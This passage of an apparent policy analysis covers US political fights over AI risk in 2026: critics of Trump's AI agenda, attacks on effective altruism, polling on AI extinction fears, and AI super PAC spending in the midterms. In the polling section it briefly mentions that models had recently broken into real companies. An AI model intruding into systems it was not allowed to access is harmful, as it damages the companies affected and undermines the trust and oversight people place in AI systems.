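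Some evangelical leaders have similar worries. In May 2025 the pastor Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore, who had both advised Trump, urged him to pursue AI without building machines that humans can't control.

On October 9, *The New American*, a magazine linked to the far-right John Birch Society, criticized Trump for calling people who resist AI "THE ENEMY". In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, Kyrylenko (2026) argues that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights. This objection is mainly about government power rather than extinction, and attacks on effective altruism don't help answer it.

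These critics haven't changed the policy. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley a "marriage of convenience" that has proved remarkably durable. Investors such as Sacks have had much better access to the president on this subject than Bannon has. Labeling AI safety as the ideology of vegans from California may also have been useful inside the party, because it gives Republican members a reason to avoid a cause that many of their voters support.

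### What the polls show

The *Politico* poll that Forlini cites appeared around the time of the September campaign and found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. She suggests that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began. That may be right, but executives were also warning about AI in the same weeks, and models had recently broken into real companies. Her article came out nine days after Trump's appearance with Huang, which was too soon to tell which of these mattered.

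Older polls by Reuters/Ipsos, YouGov and the Pew Research Center help put the number in context, though each asked something different:

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% said yes |
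| Pew, 2021 to 2025 | Whether more AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned | More concerned: 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | How large a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |

The 63% figure therefore isn't clearly higher than what Reuters/Ipsos found in 2023. It also doesn't mean that 63% of Americans expect to die because of AI, since someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster might well call the risk moderate.

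Pew's question is more useful for judging Sacks's theory, because Pew asked it repeatedly. Concern jumped 14 points in the first months after ChatGPT came out and then hardly changed for two years, while Open Philanthropy's spending on AI roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The open letters of 2023 came out during the jump, so they may have contributed. But if donors' money were the main cause, concern should have kept rising as spending grew.

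### After the midterms

Most voters seem to have been thinking of data centers, not extinction, when they voted on AI in November. Stan reports that they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow thinks anger over data centers helped them (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sataua followed several of those contests. In the table, "industry" means Leading the Future's arms and, in South Carolina, an allied super PAC that supports data centers.

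| Race | Main AI spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida's 25th District | Industry: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana's 1st District | Industry: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Conceded |
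| North Carolina's 1st District | Industry: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Conceded |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have hurt Graham in that race. Public First overstated what can be learned from the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Republicans lost all over the country, and Public First's own candidate in Florida lost despite having more than three times as much AI money behind him. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

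Effective altruists have responded to the attacks by trying to explain themselves to a public that had mostly never heard of them, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). By early December, the administration hadn't withdrawn its criticism, and the September ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems. But Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so a Republican president's attacks on "doomers" are less likely to stop a bill there.
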